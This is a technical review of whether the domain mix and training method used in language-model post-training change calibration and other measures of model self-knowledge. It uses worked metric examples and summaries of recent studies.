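# Does the domain mix of post-training data change a model's self-knowledge?

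## What is a model's self-knowledge, and how is it measured?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Developers train one in two phases. During pretraining, the model learns to continue ordinary text from the web, books and code repositories. Post-training is all the training after that, and it shapes how the model answers, reasons and converses. For post-training, developers choose how many examples to include from each of several domains, such as mathematics, programming, everyday chat and safety.

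Self-knowledge, in the technical sense, is accurate information a model has about its own knowledge, behavior or internal states. Tests of self-knowledge measure only behavior, such as whether a model gives higher confidence to its correct answers than to its incorrect ones, and don't measure consciousness.

Whether the domain mix changes a model's self-knowledge is an open question. It may not, since data such as a worked algebra problem contains nothing about the model being trained. However, models do learn facts about themselves from data that never mentions them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a case from work by Betley and colleagues in which a model, after extra training on examples of insecure code, could state "The code I write is insecure", though nobody had trained it to describe itself.

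*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) repeats Kalai and colleagues' point that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a blind guess always scores at least as well as admitting ignorance. Automatic graders for math problems usually score answers the same way. A model could therefore also learn to guess, and to sound sure, from math problems alone.

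### The stages of post-training and what goes into them

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) provides the full recipe for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, including the individual training examples. The family's reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, goes through the three training stages that are now common.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. The model sees a prompt with a response, and training raises the probability of that response, token by token. Other models wrote most of the responses in Olmo's SFT data, including the long reasoning traces, with QwQ-32B supplying much of the math and code and DeepSeek R1 supplying chat and safety responses. A hesitation in a QwQ-32B trace marks a step that was hard for QwQ-32B, and Olmo learns to reproduce the hesitation even if that step isn't hard for Olmo.

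The next stage is preference training, usually with direct preference optimization (DPO). Each example has two responses to one prompt, and training makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. For Olmo 3 Think, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model supplied the better response and a 0.6-billion-parameter one the worse. Training Olmo to imitate the larger Qwen model's traces at this stage lowered its performance, while training it on the contrast between the two models' responses raised it.

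The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model writes answers and a program scores them. For math, Olmo's program compares the final answer with a reference and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, it runs tests. The Olmo team also included chat prompts, which no program can check, and used another language model to grade the answers.

A data mixture is the set of proportions at each stage. These are the shares for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, computed from the example counts that Ettinger and colleagues list:

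| Domain | SFT (2,253,916 examples) | Preference pairs (200,000) | RLVR prompts (104,869) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math and science | 42% | 20% | 29% |
| Code | 30% | 12% | 22% |
| Chat and instruction following | 19% | 33% | 49% |
| Safety | 4% | 6% | none |
| Multilingual | 4% | 2% | none |
| Other | under 1% | 27% | none |

Only 290 of the SFT examples, roughly one in 7,800, are prompts about the model's own identity. If the other examples change what Olmo can report about itself, they do so indirectly. The table also shows that the training method and the data mixture change together from one stage to the next, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects. This problem recurs throughout research on the subject.

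### Four kinds of self-knowledge

**Calibration** is how closely a model's confidence matches its rate of correct answers. A researcher might ask a model, "What is the capital of Australia, and how likely is it, from 0 to 100 percent, that your answer is right?" If the model is calibrated, about 70 of every 100 answers it gives with 70 percent confidence will be right.

**Knowing what one knows** is a cruder judgment that a model makes before answering, as when it is asked, "Do you know who won the 1954 World Cup? Answer yes or no." *AwarenessBench* (2026) scores this judgment by then asking the model the question itself. A "yes" counts as accurate if the model answers correctly, and a "no" counts as accurate if it fails. Scores are averaged over five samples per question to reduce the effect of chance. In ordinary use, a model shows the same ability through abstention, which means declining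 to answer when it lacks the knowledge.

**Self-prediction** is a model's ability to predict its own behavior. Researchers might ask, "If someone asked you to name an animal, would you pick a mammal?" They then ask the model to name an animal in separate conversations and compare its answers with its prediction. Some also test whether a model predicts its own behavior better than another model can predict it from the same evidence, an advantage known as privileged access.

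**Reports of internal states** are a model's answers to questions such as "Do you notice anything unusual in your processing right now?" Grading an answer requires knowing the model's internal state, so researchers change that state in a known way. In concept injection, for instance, they add a vector representing a concept to the model's activations.

There are good reasons to doubt that these four measures reflect a single ability. One is that a model can be well calibrated with no self-knowledge. For example, language models in general tend to miss questions about obscure fourteenth-century bishops, so low confidence on such a question reflects the question more than the model. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) reports that across factual, retrieval and legal benchmarks, the confidence of frontier models mostly reflected a shared scale of question difficulty, with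 a different threshold for each model. A math benchmark appeared to be an exception because the reasoning models were working out the problems when asked for their confidence. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) argues more generally that much research on calibration confuses a judgment about the content with knowledge of the state of the system that generates it.

Even information specific to one model need not come from introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a case study in which a model could distinguish people and things it had knowledge of from those it did not. It seems to have used separate circuits that model its own knowledge, without inspecting its current activations. Such a model could do well at identifying what it knows and still fail every question about its internal states.

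Training experiments support the same conclusion. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) compares two tasks that look almost identical. In one, the model gives its confidence in a single answer; in the other, it picks which of two questions it is more likely to get right. Training on the comparison task did not change calibration error on the single-answer task, and discrimination changed by −0.02, which was indistinguishable from zero. Training on the single-answer task did not transfer to the comparison task either. Only training on both tasks together brought broader gains. If training on one confidence task does not improve another this similar, a gain in calibration is weak evidence that a model will also report its internal states better.

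Evidence from finished models is less clear. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) gave 524 test items to 20 models. After most answers, the model had to keep or withdraw its answer. In a separate task, it chose beforehand whether to answer directly, take a hint for half credit or decline for a quarter. The two abilities correlated at only 0.17 across models, but with 20 models the plausible range runs from −0.29 to 0.57, which is too wide to show whether they are related, as Cacioli acknowledges. Cacioli relies more on individual cases, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was the best of the 20 at selectively withdrawing wrong answers but answered directly 98.6% of the time. Sonnet may have chosen well, though, because under these payoffs answering directly is the better choice whenever the chance of success is above one half, and Sonnet scored 0.91 on the task.

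Comparing weaker and stronger models gives a clearer sign that reporting internal states and describing one's own behavior are separate abilities. Earlier work at Anthropic found that reports of internal states improve as models get stronger. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tests whether twelve models from six labs can describe how they behave across different contexts, and finds no such trend.

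### Where a confidence number comes from

Scoring a model's confidence always requires, for each question, a number for that confidence and a judgment of whether the answer is correct. Researchers get the confidence number from three main sources.

The first is the model's own output probabilities. A model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and the probability of the whole answer is their product:

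$$P = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_n$$

Here n is the length of the answer in tokens, and each q is the probability of one token, given the question and the tokens already written. For a three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the product is 0.68. Longer answers have smaller products whatever their quality, so researchers often take the n-th root, which gives 0.88 for this answer.

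Repeated sampling needs no access to probabilities. Researchers ask the same question several times and use the share of samples that agree. The result is coarse, as *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, because its precision depends on the number of samples: with five, no confidence between 0.8 and 1 is possible. It also measures consistency, which is a different thing from being right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, define output consistency for multiple-choice questions as

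$$\text{Con} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M}$$

where H(p) is the entropy of the model's distribution over the M options. Spread evenly over the options, a model scores 0; with everything on one option, it scores 1. Suppose a model puts 0.97 on one of four options and 0.01 on each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88. If the favored option is wrong, its chance of giving the right answer is 0.01.

Verbalized confidence is what the model states in its text, such as "I am 80% sure". It is the only kind of confidence most users see, and it can be a poor guide to accuracy. When Yax and colleagues asked ten open-weight models how likely they were to answer a question correctly, the average correlation between stated confidence and true accuracy was 0.04. After training for this task, it rose to 0.73, but part of the increase may come from the trained models giving their confidence through an added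 numerical output instead of words. The rating scale also matters. Dai found that over 78% of stated confidences on a scale of 0 to 100 fell on just three round numbers.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that these sources are not interchangeable. A model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated verbalized confidence, or the reverse. Verbalized confidence depends on both whether a model has the information and whether it can express it, so a change after training could come from either. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) measures several sources side by side, including confidence expressed in plain words without numbers.

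### Three scores, and an example where they disagree

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

B_m is the set of answers in bin m and N the total number of answers. Zero is perfect.

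The Brier score skips the bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better here too.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the fraction of these bets won, with a tie counting as half a win. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

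Suppose two models each answer the same 100 questions and get 80 right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.8. Model B gives 0.9 to 80 answers, of which 76 are right, and 0.5 to the other 20, of which 4 are right.

Model A's single bin has confidence 0.8 and accuracy 0.8, so its ECE is 0. Its Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. Every pair of answers is tied in confidence, so the model's AUROC is 0.5.

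Model B is underconfident on the first group (confidence 0.9, accuracy 0.95) and badly overconfident on the second (confidence 0.5, accuracy 0.20). Its ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10. For the Brier score, the 76 right answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each, the 4 wrong answers at 0.9 contribute 0.81 each, and the 20 answers at 0.5 contribute 0.25 each. These sum to 9, and dividing by 100 answers gives 0.09. AUROC compares all 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 76 × 16 = 1,216 pairs, and another 368 pairs are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is (1,216 + 184) / 1,600 = 0.875.

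| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.10 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 0.875 |

Model A has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. A user of Model B can accept the 80 answers at 0.9, expect 95% of them to be right, and look up the rest. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, makes the same argument with a similar hypothetical pair and adds measurements from real models. Keeping only the most confident half of Llama-3-8B-Base's answers raised accuracy from 47.8% to 74.0%. Doing the same for Gemma-2, a more accurate model with less informative confidence, raised accuracy from 62.7% to 80.1%, a smaller gain.

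ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If the bins are wide enough that Model B's two groups fall into the same one, its average confidence is 0.82 and its accuracy is 0.80, so its ECE drops from 0.10 to 0.02 even though the model hasn't changed.

Researchers disagree about whether ECE or AUROC matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment because it ignores whether stated confidence matches accuracy. Cacioli prefers informative confidence to a low ECE. The number itself matters to a person who reads "90% sure" and acts on it, but Cacioli has the better case for the study of self-knowledge. Relabeling Model B's 0.9 as 0.95 and its 0.5 as 0.20 lowers its ECE to zero but leaves its AUROC at 0.875. Relabeling cannot raise Model A's AUROC, because Model A gives every answer the same number. A lower ECE after training may therefore reflect only a relabeling,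 whereas a higher AUROC on the same questions means that confidence now separates right from wrong answers better. Even then, the separation may come from shared question difficulty.

### What researchers have established about post-training

In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) survey research on how language models monitor and regulate their own processing. They write that the effect of post-training on these abilities is "not yet well-established", and they list the role of training data, including its diversity, among the open questions.

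They had little evidence. There was preliminary evidence that reports of internal states vary with the post-training strategy. An early version of Cacioli's comparison between Llama-3-8B-Base and Meta's instruction-tuned version of it also suggested that most of the damage post-training did to self-knowledge was in science. Cacioli has since withdrawn the measure behind that result and repaired the automatic grader, which had failed to recognize 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, largely because it didn't detect correct answers inside longer sentences.

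The revised comparison uses the share of uncertainty about correctness that the confidence signal removes. On trivia questions, that share is 0.300 for the base model and 0.263 for the tuned one. The base model's lead is wider in science and technology (0.256 against 0.140), but the tuned model leads in sports (0.350 against 0.269) and is slightly ahead overall on a second set of questions. Post-training may well affect self-monitoring unevenly across subjects. The comparison cannot show that the data were responsible, because it covers only one pair of 8-billion-parameter models and everything about their post-training changed at once.

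The literature is firmer on calibration in the narrow sense. In a position paper without new experiments, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude that base models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback worsen their calibration. This conclusion is about training methods and doesn't settle whether the domain of the data also affects calibration.

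Developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3, and found none. Olmo 3's developers, Ettinger and colleagues, nearly ran the experiment needed to test whether domain mix changes calibration. Starting from a base of 100,000 reasoning examples, they trained separate models with up to 100,000 further examples from one category at a time. The domain made a large difference to ability. One set of instruction-following data raised the score on an instruction-following test from 35.7 to 70.4 and lowered a coding score from 35.4 to 25.0. They compared the models on nine benchmarks, most of which already mark each answer right or wrong, so measuring calibration on those would have required only a confidence for each answer.

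## Is it the data domain or the training method that matters?

Comparing finished models rarely shows whether the domain or the training method matters, because each domain tends to come with its own method. A program can check a math answer or run code, so developers mostly train those subjects with RLVR. Dialogue usually goes through preference training, because no program can check whether a reply to a worried parent is good. Written demonstrations, on any subject, go through SFT. If a model with a lot of math in its post-training is more overconfident than a model with a lot of chat, the cause could be the math or the 1-or-0 reward that came with it, and comparing the two models can't show which.

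### What a clean test holds fixed

To isolate the effect of domain, researchers would need to train identical copies of one model on different subjects, using the same objective, number of examples and response length. The trained models would also need to be equally accurate, and their confidence would have to be measured in the same way.

The starting checkpoint matters because later training builds on earlier training. Ettinger and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of their final RLVR mixture on two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo, one post-trained with only SFT and the other with SFT and DPO. The DPO version consistently performed better. However, they filtered the prompts separately for each starting model, removing those it could already solve, so the two runs used somewhat different training sets drawn from the same mixture.

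The objective has to stay the same because identical responses can help under one objective and hurt under another, as happened with Olmo's preference data. The number of examples also matters because a model that trains for longer usually changes more, whatever the subject of the data.

When confidence is the product of token probabilities, longer responses tend to get lower confidence, and math solutions are much longer than trivia answers. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), which tracks confident errors through post-training, controls for length by comparing stages on answers that average about 3.2 tokens at every stage.

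It is easy to overlook that accuracy affects calibration error. A model that puts 0.95 on every answer and gets 80% right has an ECE of 0.15. If training raises its accuracy to 90% and leaves its confidence alone, its ECE drops to 0.05, though its confidence is no more informative than before. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) is about a different side effect of training, but its method of matching scores could help here. Its experiments cover three base models, with five SFT runs and five RLVR runs for each. Where one method scored higher, the researchers also evaluated a checkpoint from the stronger run whose score was closest to the weaker run's. The matched checkpoint may have seen a different amount of data, so reporting both the original and matched comparisons is probably the best anyone can do.

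As for the confidence measure, two studies that read confidence at different points in a response can rank the same models in opposite orders.

Experiments that meet most of these conditions are rare. One ablation varies the domain of preference data, but it measures reports of internal states, not calibration. For calibration, researchers have mostly held the data roughly fixed and changed the training method. Those experiments don't measure the effect of domain, but they show how large an effect the method can have, which a domain study has to rule out.

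### Why the objective should affect calibration

Pretraining and SFT both minimize log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the text that came next. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability. Rewards for correct answers don't have this property.

Take a type of question with two possible answers, A and B. A is right 60% of the time and B is right 40% of the time, and the model has no way to tell which questions are which. Let p be the probability it gives to A. Its average log loss is

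$$L(p) = -0.6\ln p - 0.4\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest at p = 0.6. Now suppose that the model samples an answer and gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. Its average reward is

$$R(p) = 0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$$

which keeps rising until p = 1.

| Probability on A | Log loss (lower is better) | Reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.520 |
| 0.70 | 0.696 | 0.540 |
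| 0.99 | 1.848 | 0.598 |

If an answer is correct 60% of the time, log loss heavily penalizes raising its probability from 0.60 to 0.99, but a reward that scores only the answer favors the increase. A model that fully maximizes this reward becomes certain of the answer, even though it is wrong 40% of the time. Calibration rewards differ because they also score the stated confidence.

DPO gets to a similar place by another route. Its loss for one pair of responses is

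$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

Here y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one, π is the probability under the model in training, π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, σ is the logistic function, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to a change in the bracket. Suppose A is the preferred response in 60% of pairs. The loss is lowest when β times the bracket, with A as y_w, equals ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. With β at 0.05, the bracket has to reach 8.1, which multiplies the odds of A by about 3,300. A model that started out perfectly calibrated at 0.6 would finish at 0.9998. Real training usually stops well short of that, but it moves the probability in this direction.

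In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) develop the log-loss part of the argument into a theory of when models become calibrated without being trained for it. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no remapping of its confidence levels would lower its log loss. If a model is right on only 60% of the questions where it has 70% confidence, shifting some probability away from its top answers on those questions would reduce the loss. They also assume, with partial theoretical support, that pretraining makes any improvement that is easy to learn. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration to survive DPO or RLVR, though it doesn't predict that they must ruin it.

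The training objective determines whether training favors calibration, but the data also matters because log loss only favors calibration to the answers in the training set. A model learns the true 60% if the training answers reflect it. Developers often keep only correct responses from a teacher model, however, in which case the training answers are always right and the guarantee no longer covers the model's own error rate. The theory also applies only to questions that resemble the training data. For example, Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a test built around common human misconceptions. In principle, one model can be calibrated in several domains at once if it can recognize a question's domain and predict the spread of its own answers.

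### Three methods on the same questions

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) test the effect of the objective most directly in *Know When You're Wrong*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 1,600 steps with each of SFT, DPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common RLVR algorithm that scores several sampled answers to the same question against each other. All three runs used the same questions, drawn from reading comprehension, news classification, common sense, grade-school math and trivia. For classification, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label relative to the other labels. For math and trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes".

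| | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

For the trivia questions, Xie and colleagues sorted each model's answers into ten equal groups by confidence. In the fifth group, every model was right about 45% of the time. The SFT model's average confidence was 0.457, almost the same as its accuracy, while the starting model's was 1.000 and the GRPO model's was 0.011. In the next group up, the GRPO model was right 67% of the time, and its confidence jumped to 0.959. The reward favors this jump because GRPO gave the model a point for each correct yes-or-no verdict on its own answers. The best policy is then a firm "No" whenever an answer is more likely wrong than right, and a firm "Yes" otherwise.

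The results support a weaker claim than Xie and colleagues' conclusion that SFT produces calibration and reward-based training damages it. GRPO and DPO both lowered ECE from its starting value, which Xie and colleagues attribute to higher accuracy (for GRPO, accuracy rose by 2.4 points while ECE fell by 2.8). The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment is better evidence that GRPO failed to repair calibration than that GRPO damaged it. The SFT data also came from the training portions of the test benchmarks and included examples of the yes-or-no self-evaluation, so the SFT model practiced the task that produced its confidence score. For math and trivia, the rejected response in each DPO pair was an empty string, so those pairs taught the model to prefer a correct answer to no answer and never contrasted right answers with wrong ones. DPO lowered AUROC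 on math from 0.773 to 0.629, but ordinary preference data might not have that effect.

### The Mistral lineage, and the effect of written-out reasoning

Nakkiran and colleagues tested their theory with a measure of confidence that doesn't depend on wording. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris is 70%.

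They applied this to three models from one lineage: Mistral-7B, a version with SFT, and a version with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the SFT version were better calibrated, as the theory suggests. However, the DPO stage added data and training as well as a new loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. In the wider survey of more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama-family models, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, but many instruction-tuned models were not, usually because they were overconfident.

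*The Alignment Paradox* complicates the idea that SFT is harmless. It follows Tülu 3, an openly documented post-training recipe, from the base model through SFT, DPO and RLVR. With answer length held constant, SFT alone raised the share of confident errors from 0.28% to 1.16% (63 errors to 258). DPO and RLVR then increased confident errors much more, by a factor of up to 13.7 across the Mistral and Llama lineages. The number of confident errors doesn't measure calibration directly, because a model that becomes surer of all its answers, right or wrong, will make more of them. Still, a fourfold rise would be surprising if SFT preserved the base model's calibration. SFT on curated answers may well explain the rise.

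Nakkiran and colleagues found that even base models, which have had no post-training, were poorly calibrated when they worked through math problems step by step. The same models were calibrated on the same kinds of problems when they answered immediately, so math as a subject wasn't the cause. The theory requires a model to predict the distribution of its final answers before it writes the first token, which it usually can't do when it needs ten lines of working to reach an answer.

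The base models that reasoned were underconfident. If 30 of 50 solutions to a problem reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones, the measured confidence is only 60%, even though the most common answer is right. On the grade-school problems in GSM8K, the most common answer was right almost every time. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on harder competition-style problems.

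To check the explanation, the researchers trained small add-ons for Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes to predict, from the question alone, which answers the model would give. Calibration was worst where the add-ons predicted poorly, mainly when the models reasoned step by step. The check covers 15 combinations of model and response style, all on GSM8K, so it is only supporting evidence.

Response style seriously complicates comparisons between domains. Models usually learn to write long solutions from math data but not from trivia data. If a researcher trains one copy of a model on each and finds worse calibration after math, the difference may be due only to response style.

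### Three methods on the same math problems

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, keep the subject fixed more strictly. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained three models on the same mixture of math problems. The SFT model imitated solutions with correct final answers from a 32-billion-parameter teacher. The RL model wrote its own solutions and received a reward for correct ones. The third model, trained by on-policy distillation, also wrote its own solutions, but the teacher supplied a target distribution for every token.

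Their confidence measure is based on how concentrated the model's probability is on its top 20 candidates for the next token. They used it in three ways. Before any reasoning, confidence on the first token should predict whether the model will solve the problem. During the reasoning, a drop in confidence can signal that a solution should be abandoned to save computation. Afterwards, average confidence over each whole solution can determine which of 256 attempts are counted in the vote on the final answer.

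| | Before: AUROC, average of four benchmarks | During: accuracy gain on AIME 2025 at 30% of the token budget | After: accuracy change when only the most confident 10% vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.526 | +8.5 points | −5.4 points |
| RL | 0.320 | +3.0 points | +5.4 points |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | +5.0 points | −5.0 points |

Each method performs best once. Li and colleagues attribute this to how confidence changes over the course of a solution. In the SFT model, correct solutions have slightly higher confidence than incorrect ones almost throughout. In the RL model, confidence is indistinguishable between the two at first and diverges once the model has committed to an approach. After on-policy distillation, correct solutions have higher confidence early on, but incorrect ones end up with higher confidence.

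Some of these rankings are less secure than they appear in the table. The AIME sets, from a high-school competition, have only 30 problems each. On MATH500, which has 500, early stopping gained 6.6 points for on-policy distillation and 4.6 for SFT, the opposite of the order on AIME. The RL model's AUROC before reasoning was 0.320, well below chance, so it tended to have *higher* confidence on problems it would fail. Reversing its confidence ranking would give an AUROC of 0.680, better than on-policy distillation. The first token therefore still contained information about whether the model would succeed, although reversed confidence is worse than uninformative confidence for a user who takes it at face value.

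The experiment nearly isolates the effect of the training method. It holds the starting checkpoint, the source of the problems and the confidence measure constant, and the models have similar accuracies under ordinary majority voting (57.4% to 59.8%). It doesn't hold the responses constant, and the filter on teacher solutions probably removed some of the hardest problems from the SFT set. The experiment shows that, within one domain, the training method alone can change where in a response confidence is informative, and even whether higher confidence indicates a correct or an incorrect answer. If a domain study measures confidence at only one point in the response, a change in where confidence is informative could therefore look like a gain or loss in self-knowledge.

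### Llama-3-8B, before and after the correction

The comparison of Llama-3-8B-Base with its instruction-tuned version does not vary the data domain or the training method in a controlled way. Other work has cited its early results as evidence that post-training harms self-monitoring most in science, which would be a domain effect, but Cacioli has since replaced the measure behind those results.

The original measure, M-ratio, comes from perception experiments in which a person decides whether a faint signal was present and then rates their confidence. Researchers calculate how well the person tells signal from no signal and how well they would have to do so to produce their pattern of confidence ratings, then divide the second number by the first. Open trivia questions involve no such decision, so applying M-ratio to them means computing both numbers from the same table of confidence and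 correctness, which forces the ratio toward 1. The remaining differences between models mostly reflected the shape of their confidence distributions. The base model's confidence varied more across its wrong answers than its right ones, while the tuned model's varied more across its right answers.

The replacement is metacognitive information, the share of uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

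$$\text{metacognitive information} = \frac{I(\text{correct};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

H is the entropy of being right or wrong, and I is the mutual information between correctness and confidence. The value is 0 for Model A from the earlier worked example, which gives every answer the same confidence, and 0.48 for Model B.

Separately, the automatic grader could mark correct answers wrong when they were full sentences. It accepted an answer if it matched a reference exactly or was at least 85% similar to it, character by character, but "It's Paris" is only 67% similar to "Paris". Such errors lower the measured accuracy of models that answer in sentences. They also count confident correct answers as confident mistakes, which makes confidence look less informative than it is.

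| | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| **Original measure (M-ratio)** | | |
| TriviaQA, all questions | 1.048 | 0.983 |
| TriviaQA, science and technology | 1.202 | 0.788 |
| **New measure (metacognitive information)** | | |
| TriviaQA, all questions | 0.292 | 0.276 |
| TriviaQA, science and technology | 0.240 | 0.162 |
| Natural Questions | 0.140 | 0.192 |

Under the new measure, science is the weakest domain for the base model, the tuned model and Mistral-7B-Instruct, while geography is the weakest for Gemma-2. Whatever makes confidence less informative in science was therefore already there after pretraining. M-ratio had made it look as if post-training damaged a particular strength, because it ranked science as the base model's best domain and the tuned model's worst. Post-training may have made the weakness in science worse, but the results don't show general damage, since the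 tuned model leads on Natural Questions by 0.192 to 0.140. These figures predate the grader repair, which narrowed that lead but didn't change which model was ahead in any of the three comparisons.

*Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) builds on the original domain scores and proposes that developers find a model's weakest domain, train on that domain alone, and check that the others don't get worse. By M-ratio, Mistral-7B-Instruct's weakest domain was arts and literature. When Cacioli first replaced that measure, arts and literature became the model's strongest domain, so a developer who had followed the proposal would have trained on the wrong one.

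Even under the new measure, the difference between base and tuned Llama is fragile, and it is only 0.016 across all the TriviaQA questions in the table. The base model's metacognitive information varied by 0.101 depending on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, while the tuned model's hardly changed. The two models also differed in accuracy, and Cacioli points out that a more accurate model's remaining errors tend to be near misses, which are harder to identify from confidence. The gap in science is larger, at 0.078, and has the same direction under both measures. It would be reasonable to test it by training copies of one base model on science and on other subjects with the same objective.

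## Does training on reasoning traces improve calibration?

A reasoning trace can give a model evidence about its own reliability before it states a confidence. A model that answers immediately doesn't have this evidence. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) examine a trace from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen2.5 model that learned to reason by imitating traces from DeepSeek R1. Asked which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500, the model recalled that Cleisthenes created it, considered Pericles, rejected him, and went over the details once more. The researchers stopped the trace at each token and had the model give an answer and a confidence. The answer was always Cleisthenes, but the confidence rose when the model confirmed it, fell when the model considered Pericles, and rose again after it rejected him. If Pericles had been harder to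 rule out, the final confidence would presumably have been lower.

The mechanism doesn't require privileged access, because another reader of the same trace could notice how easily Pericles was dropped and arrive at a similar confidence estimate.

### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same four 32-billion-parameter families (Qwen2.5, GLM-4, EXAONE-3.5 and Qwen3). They drew 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA contain short factual questions, and the other four are the math and non-math parts of two hard multiple-choice exams, SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro. Each model reasoned about the question, then about its confidence, and then picked one of ten labeled confidence ranges, from "Almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1).

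The reasoning model did better on every reported measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. That count leaves out ECE on the exam questions, which is reported in the appendix. Including it adds a fourth exception, because R1-Distill-Qwen had a worse ECE on MMLU-Pro math (0.105) than its counterpart (0.094).

Higher accuracy doesn't explain the gains on factual questions. GLM-Z1, a reasoning model, was 7 points less accurate on NonambigQA than the non-reasoning GLM-4, yet its confidence was better calibrated (ECE of 0.209 against 0.246) and better at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of 0.721 against 0.643). Much of the difference arises because non-reasoning models hardly vary their confidence. For example, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct put more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers in the top two confidence ranges.

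Qwen3 should give the cleanest comparison, because the same weights can answer with or without a reasoning trace. But the main figures for Qwen3 with reasoning on match those for a different model, QwQ-32B, to the third decimal in every column, which looks like a copying error. A separate run, in which the models chose a verbal label with no number attached, doesn't have this duplication and also shows an improvement with reasoning. On TriviaQA, turning reasoning on lowered Qwen3's ECE from 0.169 to 0.079 and raised its AUROC from 0.673 to 0.778.

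### What in the trace helps

To see when calibration improves, Yoon and colleagues cut traces off at 10% intervals, from 0% to their full length, and asked for an answer and a confidence at each cut. On the two factual sets, the reasoning models' calibration improved steadily on almost every measure as the trace went on. The ordinary models mostly showed no trend, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before they had reasoned. Appending "Wait," to make a reasoning model continue past the natural end of its trace didn't reliably improve calibration further.

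The next experiment involved no training. The researchers put three R1-Distill traces, written for other TriviaQA questions, into the prompts of ordinary models as examples. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. Qwen2.5 and EXAONE-3.5 also improved on both factual sets, but by less. Training on traces may therefore help mainly because it gets a model to write them.

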